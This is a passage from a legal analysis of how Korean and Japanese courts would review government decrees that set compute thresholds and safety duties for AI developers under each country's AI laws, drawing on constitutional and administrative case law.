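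The developer could then argue that the threshold is an essential matter because it decides who must obey the law. The court held in 1999 that the fee amount was essential, and both numbers determine how large a burden the law places on people. But the fee fell on almost every household, while very few companies train models of this size. The National Assembly also decided the more important questions itself, including whether large models need safety measures, what those measures are and what happens to developers that ignore them. The threshold is closer to the order in which regions received free middle school.

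The two extra conditions are the weakest part of the decree. The Act requires the government to set a computing threshold, but the text of Article 32 does not provide for exempting models above that threshold because they are not cutting-edge or do not threaten rights. A court could find that the decree narrowed the statute, which the Supreme Court's test forbids when it amounts to new legislation. The government would reply that a "standard" for computation can include other features of a model, or that the conditions only express the purpose of the Act.

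Few parties seem likely to bring this case. Developers benefit from the conditions, which reduce the number of companies with duties, and a citizen who wanted wider coverage would struggle to show that the decree directly infringed a right. A developer that the ministry had already classified as covered might have a reason to sue. If it persuaded a court that the conditions were invalid and that the numerical threshold could not remain valid without them, Article 32 would have no threshold until the government issued a new decree.

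A challenge based on the burden would probably fail as well. Developers must manage risks and report on them, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) observes that their models stay available as long as they do so. This burden is much lighter than that of a staffing rule that closes a newspaper. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, argues that computation does not reliably predict risk and that Korea should drop it from Article 32. A developer could use this to claim that the rule is unsuited to its purpose, but Korean judges do not usually require a perfect measure, and the extra conditions exclude large models that are harmless.

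The threshold therefore looks fairly secure at its present level. It would look less secure at 10^22, because the duties would then reach small firms and university laboratories, which a reader of Article 32 would not expect them to cover. The government can raise or lower the Korean threshold, whereas an official can only raise the one in the FRONTIER Act. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations proved dangerous, the government could amend the decree to cover it, provided the model also met the other two conditions.

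Such an amendment could be quick. The ministry proposed changes to the AI decree on 21 May 2026 and planned to bring them into force on 21 July, according to Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*. These changes mostly concerned matters such as which groups count as vulnerable to exclusion from AI, so lowering the threshold would meet more opposition and might take longer, though it would still be much faster than a typical US rulemaking.

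The ministry's notices are open to a different objection, because Articles 75 and 95 mention only decrees and ordinances. In 2004 the Constitutional Court accepted that a statute may also delegate to a notice, but mainly for technical or minor matters where this is unavoidable. A method for estimating training computation fits that description well. A notice that defined "cutting-edge" would be riskier, because it would decide which companies have duties. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* shows that the September 2025 draft moved toward this by leaving the additional criteria to a notice. A decree may pass on a specific detail, but not the whole matter the statute assigned to it.

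The general clause on high-impact AI would be harder to defend than the threshold if the government used it aggressively. The ten listed areas indicate what a decree might add, so adding another safety-critical industry should cause little difficulty. Adding AI systems that rank political news would be harder to defend. The government could claim that they affect basic rights, but no listed area resembles the news media, and the 2002 decision suggests that judges would apply a stricter test to a rule about speech.

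Licensing AI training would need a new statute, since the Act does not require anyone to get permission. The legislature would also have to state the conditions for a license. In the *Solicitation Ban case* (1998), the Constitutional Court of Korea struck down a law that banned public fundraising in principle and left exceptions to officials' discretion. A law that banned large training runs unless a minister chose to approve them would be open to the same objection.

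### Challenges so far

The press does not appear to have reported any lawsuit against the Act or its decree by late 2026, although a complaint could be pending at the Constitutional Court without much publicity. Developers have little reason to sue while the ministry is not imposing fines, and even the maximum fine would be less than the legal fees. Without corrective orders, administrative courts also have nothing to review.

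Little time is left to file a direct complaint about the original decree. A complainant must file within 90 days of learning of the infringement and within one year of its beginning. A developer that had a covered model on 22 January 2026 therefore has until about 22 January 2027 at the latest, and its 90-day limit has probably already passed. A company whose first covered model comes later would have its own deadline, and anyone who receives a corrective order could still challenge the decree in court.

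The National Assembly may change the law before a court reviews it. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reported on 6 November that the national AI strategy committee had decided to amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except for defense and security, which the Act does not cover. Amending Article 32 to set a range for the compute threshold, such as 10^25 to 10^27, would resolve most of the objection under Article 75 of the Constitution and still let the government adjust the number by decree.

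## Japan: the AI Promotion Act and review of cabinet orders and ordinances

Japan's AI Promotion Act sets no compute threshold and, unlike Korea's AI law, leaves almost nothing to be set by decree. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. By early December 2026 the government had issued no decree under it that binds AI developers, so Japanese courts had no such decree to defer to or strike down.

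The claim that Japanese courts defer to decrees must therefore rest on cases about other subjects. In those cases, the Supreme Court has let the Diet delegate very broadly, but it has also struck down decrees that exceeded the statute. These rulings will matter more for AI if the Diet adds binding duties to the Act, as the government now proposes.

### What the Act delegates

The Act has 28 articles, most of which give tasks to the government itself. The table follows the English text in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025).

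| Article | What it provides | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Businesses that develop or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures | A duty in general words, with no penalty |
| 13 | The government sets guidelines in line with international norms | None directly |
| 16 | The government studies AI trends and harmful cases, then gives guidance and advice | No duty to answer questions or follow the advice |
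| 18 | The cabinet adopts a basic plan for AI | None directly |
| 28 | Cabinet orders settle further matters about the AI Strategic Headquarters | None |

Article 28 is the Act's only general delegation to cabinet orders, and it covers only the headquarters, a body of all cabinet ministers chaired by the Prime Minister. The Act contains no fines, licenses or power to order a company to do anything. The duty to cooperate in Article 7 comes closest to a binding duty, but the article does not specify what cooperation requires, and a court could hardly enforce it against a company that ignored a request.

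The drafters chose this light approach partly because Japan was lagging in developing and using AI, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. An expert panel, the AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, had also recommended leaving AI in essential services to the laws that already govern each industry. Those laws still apply, so a hospital or bank that uses AI has binding duties under them.

The cabinet adopted its first plan, the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, Government of Japan, 2025), on 23 December 2025, four days after the headquarters had approved the guidelines. *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, Government of Japan, 2026) followed less than seven months later. Neither plan binds any company. The second plan assigns tasks to named ministries, such as expanding the staff of the AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models. It describes the guidelines and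 related measures as encouraging businesses and citizens to take voluntary steps. It also promises more agile use of Article 16 and a continuing review of the Act.

### Administrative guidance

Japanese officials have long relied on administrative guidance, which consists of legally nonbinding requests, recommendations or advice to a particular person or company. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1993, officials giving guidance must stay within their agency's responsibilities and rely on voluntary cooperation, and they may not treat anyone worse for refusing. Companies often comply anyway, because the same ministry may later decide whether they get a permit or a subsidy.

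Suppose the Cabinet Office studies a new model under Article 16 and advises the developer to delay its release by a month. The usual way to challenge an official act in Japan is a suit to revoke it, but courts accept such suits only against acts that directly create or determine legal rights and duties. Advice does neither, so the court would dismiss the case without considering whether the advice was sensible or whether Article 16 supported it. If the developer instead asked for a declaration that it did not have to comply, the government could agree, leaving no dispute for the court to decide.

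Courts do intervene when guidance turns into pressure. Musashino, a city in western Tokyo, asked apartment builders to help pay for schools and was prepared to withhold water from those that refused. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that the city had acted illegally toward a builder who had paid about 15 million yen. A company can seek damages in such a case even though it cannot have the guidance revoked.

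In 2005 the Supreme Court went further and allowed a revocation suit against a recommendation. The governor of Toyama had advised an applicant to drop plans for a new hospital. The advice was not binding, but a hospital that ignored it would very probably be refused a place in the public health insurance system, and few hospitals can survive without one. An AI developer could rely on the decision if refusing advice reliably led to a serious official penalty, such as exclusion from government contracts, but the AI Promotion Act does not attach any such penalty to refusing advice.

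When a court dismisses a suit over guidance, it does not review the government's reading of the law, so the dismissal is not deference of the kind US courts gave agencies under Chevron. The government keeps its policy in both cases, but a company remains legally free to ignore guidance, whereas it must obey a binding decree that a court has upheld.

### The proposal for binding duties

In 2026 the government decided that guidance was not enough. On 22 October, the Chief Cabinet Secretary asked the responsible minister to proceed with revising the AI Promotion Act and related laws (首相官邸, *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議*, 2026). A working group of seven academics, lawyers and business representatives first met six days later.

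*AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that some members of the working group thought Article 16 worked only in part. One problem is that it refers to cases where someone's rights have already been infringed, so it is a poor basis for demanding information about a danger that has not yet caused harm. The newspaper also reported that the group's outline of 18 November said some companies had not cooperated with studies under Article 16, without naming them.

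The outline would require providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand further reports, make recommendations and issue orders. A company would not be punished just for failing to take a safety measure, only for disobeying the government afterward. The outline is not quite clear about which kinds of disobedience would be punished. Its list of provisions attaches penalties to reporting duties and orders, but another passage also mentions ignoring a recommendation. If the final bill penalized ignoring a recommendation, the recommendation would no longer be mere guidance, and a developer would have a good argument for challenging it in court immediately.

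On 27 November a government panel outlined a draft bill with the same main elements. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026) reports that the bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The government still has to finish the bill and submit it to the Diet.

The working group's outline would cover a foreign developer once people in Japan used its service to a certain extent, but it set no threshold for how capable a model must be. One member thought the law might need to measure abilities as well as computing. If the Diet does not set the threshold itself, it will probably leave that to a cabinet order or a ministerial ordinance, which would give Japan a binding AI decree much like Korea's.

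### What the Constitution lets a decree do

Article 41 of the Constitution makes the Diet the "sole law-making organ of the State". Article 73(6) lets the cabinet issue orders to carry out the Constitution and statutes, but an order may contain criminal penalties only if a statute authorizes them. Ordinary statutes extend this limit, so that neither a cabinet order nor a ministerial ordinance may impose duties or restrict rights unless a statute authorizes it.

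These rules replaced the system under the Meiji Constitution of 1889, which let the emperor issue orders to maintain public order or promote welfare without authority from a statute, as long as they did not alter existing laws. Today the cabinet could not create a reporting duty for AI developers on its own. It also could not easily rely on Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, which lets the government take "other necessary measures". That phrase follows a list of guidance, advice and information, so a court would probably read it as covering only similar voluntary measures.

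Japan has no constitutional court, so the ordinary courts consider these limits when they decide an actual dispute. A developer could challenge the statute by arguing that the Diet delegated power too vaguely, or accept the statute and argue that the decree exceeds it. Japanese judges treat these two arguments very differently.

### Delegating too vaguely

The leading case on vague delegation arose in 1967, when a postal worker in Sarufutsu, a village in Hokkaido, put up posters for Socialist candidates outside working hours. The National Public Service Act let the National Personnel Authority, an agency in charge of civil service rules, list "political acts" that government employees were forbidden to engage in. Violators faced up to three years in prison. The statute gave some examples, such as soliciting political donations, but it offered the Authority almost no guidance on what else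 to forbid.

Two lower courts acquitted the man. In November 1974 the Supreme Court convicted him, 11 to 4, and fined him 5,000 yen. It dealt with the delegation in a few sentences, finding that the statute obviously meant acts that might damage the political neutrality of public employees. The four dissenters thought the Diet could not let an agency define a crime without separating acts that deserved prison from those that deserved only workplace discipline.

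The decision is very lenient for a case involving both criminal punishment and political speech, where courts might be expected to require the most from the legislature. The delegation would have been harder to uphold under Korea's predictability test. Japan's Supreme Court has never struck down a statute for delegating too vaguely.

But the Court has narrowed the Sarufutsu rule. In 2012 it acquitted a pension office employee who had delivered Communist Party newspapers on his days off. It read the statute, and therefore the Authority's list, as covering only acts that pose a real risk to political neutrality. The employee posed no such risk because he had no managerial role and delivered the papers anonymously.

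An AI statute that required safety measures for models above "a level of performance specified by cabinet order" would almost certainly survive this kind of challenge. A developer would have a much better chance of success challenging the order itself.

### Online sales of medicines

In 2006 the Diet revised the Pharmaceutical Affairs Act and divided non-prescription medicines into three classes by risk. Pharmacists or other trained sellers had to provide information about the riskier ones. A health ministry ordinance, in force from June 2009, then required sellers to hand over medicines in the two higher-risk classes in person. The ordinance stopped online pharmacies from selling many common products, including cold remedies, to most customers.

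Two online sellers, Kenko.com and Wellnet, sued. On 11 January 2013 the Supreme Court held that the ordinance exceeded the statute and was void. The statute did not mention face-to-face sales or a ban on mail order, and its rules on providing information did not clearly rule out providing it remotely.

Besides the statute's wording, the Court considered that online sales had been lawful before, that many customers wanted them, and that people inside and outside the government had openly opposed a ban. The ordinance also considerably restricted the freedom to do business, which Article 22 of the Constitution protects. The Court therefore required the statute, read together with its legislative history, to show clearly an intention to delegate such a power. It found no clear sign of that intention in either.

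The Japanese court decided for itself what the Diet had delegated, as US courts now do, and required clear authority for a serious restriction. Under Chevron, the ministry might well have won, because it had a plausible argument that selling medicine safely requires an in-person conversation.

After the ruling, the Diet could still restrict online sales by statute. Later in 2013 it opened most non-prescription medicines to online sale but required face-to-face sales for a small group, such as drugs that had recently stopped needing a prescription. The Supreme Court upheld this statutory restriction in 2021.

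### Izumisano and the hometown tax

Japan's hometown tax program lets people donate to a municipality they choose and deduct most of the donation from their taxes. Many municipalities send gifts in return. Izumisano, a city near Osaka, attracted donors with unusually generous gifts, including Amazon vouchers, and received almost 50 billion yen in the 2018 fiscal year, about a tenth of the national total. The internal affairs ministry had advised municipalities to keep gifts below 30 percent of a donation's value and to offer only local products, but the advice was not binding.

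In 2019 the Diet enacted similar limits and let the minister set standards for admitting municipalities to the program. The standards excluded municipalities that, since November 2018, had used gifts contrary to the program's purpose to raise far more money than others. The minister excluded Izumisano for what it had done before the law took effect.

The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the city on 30 June 2020. It accepted that people could fairly call the city's conduct immoderate. But the Local Autonomy Act forbids national officials to treat a municipality worse for ignoring advice, and excluding the city had much the same effect. The Court therefore looked for a clear basis in the tax law but found none. The law let the minister set standards for how municipalities raise donations, and that wording most naturally referred to their conduct under the new system.

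A future AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. For example, the Diet might create a register of approved AI suppliers, and an ordinance might then exclude any company that had disregarded the 2025 guidelines or declined to answer questions under Article 16. The Administrative Procedure Act protects companies that refuse guidance much as the Local Autonomy Act protects cities. An excluded company would therefore have a strong case unless the new statute clearly allowed the exclusion.

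### The welfare benefit cuts

The third defeat concerned how a ministry used a power it plainly had. The Public Assistance Act lets the health minister set the level of welfare benefits, which must meet but not exceed the needs of a minimum standard of living. Between 2013 and 2015 the ministry cut the basic living allowance by an average of 6.5 percent. Most of the savings came from an adjustment for falling prices. The ministry calculated that the prices of goods relevant to welfare households had dropped 4.78 percent between 2008 and 2011.

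On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court found this adjustment unlawful and cancelled the cuts for recipients in Osaka and Aichi. It acknowledged that the minister had discretion on a technical policy question. But earlier ministers had set benefits mainly by comparing the spending of welfare households and other households, and this time the ministry had relied on prices alone. The ministry had not submitted the method to its own expert panel and could not adequately explain why a fall in prices measured the gap between the two groups. The court upheld a second adjustment, which redistributed benefits among households of different ages and sizes, and refused to award damages.

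This review of the ministry's reasoning was fairly demanding, considering how much freedom the statute gives the minister. But even after the win, most recipients could recover only part of the money, because in November 2025 the ministry replaced the 4.78 percent cut with a new one of 2.49 percent.

### When decrees survive

These decisions are unusual in Japan, where plaintiffs lose the large majority of administrative cases. Courts have also upheld decrees that considerably narrowed a statute. A weapons law once let owners register swords of artistic value, but the ministry's rule limited registration to Japanese swords. In 1990 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal to register two Spanish sabers, reasoning that the statute had left the standards to the ministry's expert judgment.

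In a 1992 case about the Ikata nuclear plant, the Court gave similar weight to expertise. It asked whether the government's safety standards were unreasonable in light of current science, and whether the experts who applied them had made a serious mistake or omission, rather than deciding for itself whether the reactor was safe. The government had to explain its reasoning first, and if it failed to do so, a court could presume the decision unreasonable.

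Japanese courts therefore defer on technical judgments, but much less on whether the Diet gave the ministry the relevant power, particularly when a decree prohibits something people could lawfully do before.

### How a binding AI ordinance would fare

Suppose the Diet amends the AI Promotion Act to require providers of AI above a performance level set by cabinet order to take "the measures necessary to ensure safety", and leaves the details to a ministerial ordinance. The wording is invented, but it resembles the November outline.

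Courts would probably uphold a cabinet order that set the level at 10^26 operations, because the statute would require the cabinet to choose a level and judges would treat the choice as technical. The cabinet could later lower it to 5 × 10^25 if smaller models became dangerous. A level of 10^22 would be harder to defend. The working group wanted to cover only AI that could play a central role in causing serious harm, and if the statute included that limit, an order covering ordinary models would exceed it. Under Ikata, a court might judge the level by what experts know at the time of the lawsuit, which suggests that the government should update it as the science changes.

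An ordinance that required developers to test their models and keep records would probably also survive judicial review, because testing is a safety measure in the ordinary sense of the term.

Under the medicines case, an ordinance that kept a model off the market until the AI Safety Institute approved it would be very hard to defend. The developer would argue that such a ban severely restricts its business and that "measures necessary to ensure safety" does not clearly authorize one. It could also cite the legislative history, since the November outline called it inappropriate to regulate AI development and use as such, and Google had asked the working group to avoid duties that apply before release. The government would reply that a model capable of helping terrorists is far more dangerous than a cold remedy. That danger might justify the Diet in passing a strict statute, but it would not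 show that the Diet had already done so.

In the medicines decision, the Court relied on a combination of facts, including an existing trade and a public dispute about banning it, so the decision does not mean that every restriction on business needs explicit words. A developer would have a stronger claim if the ordinance removed a model that Japanese customers already used than if it delayed a new kind of model. A court might also accept general wording if ministers had told the Diet during the debate that the ordinance would require approval before release. The government would be safest putting the approval requirement in the statute and leaving the tests to the ordinance.

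The welfare decision would matter most if an ordinance set a pass mark for AI models. For example, if the ordinance allowed release only when a model failed a certain share of tests on biological weapons, the ministry would need to show why the tests measured real danger. If the ministry changed its method without consulting the AI Safety Institute or another expert body, it would invite the same criticism that led to its loss in the welfare case.

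A developer ordered to withdraw a model could sue to revoke the order, normally within six months, and challenge the ordinance in the same case. A developer could also sue before receiving any order, as the online pharmacies did, and ask the court to declare that it was free to continue selling. Either route could be slow. The ban on online medicine sales stayed in force for more than three and a half years before the Supreme Court found it void, which is longer than most AI models remain on the market. A court can suspend an order in the meantime to prevent serious harm, but the Prime Minister has a statutory power, unused for decades, to block the suspension by objecting.
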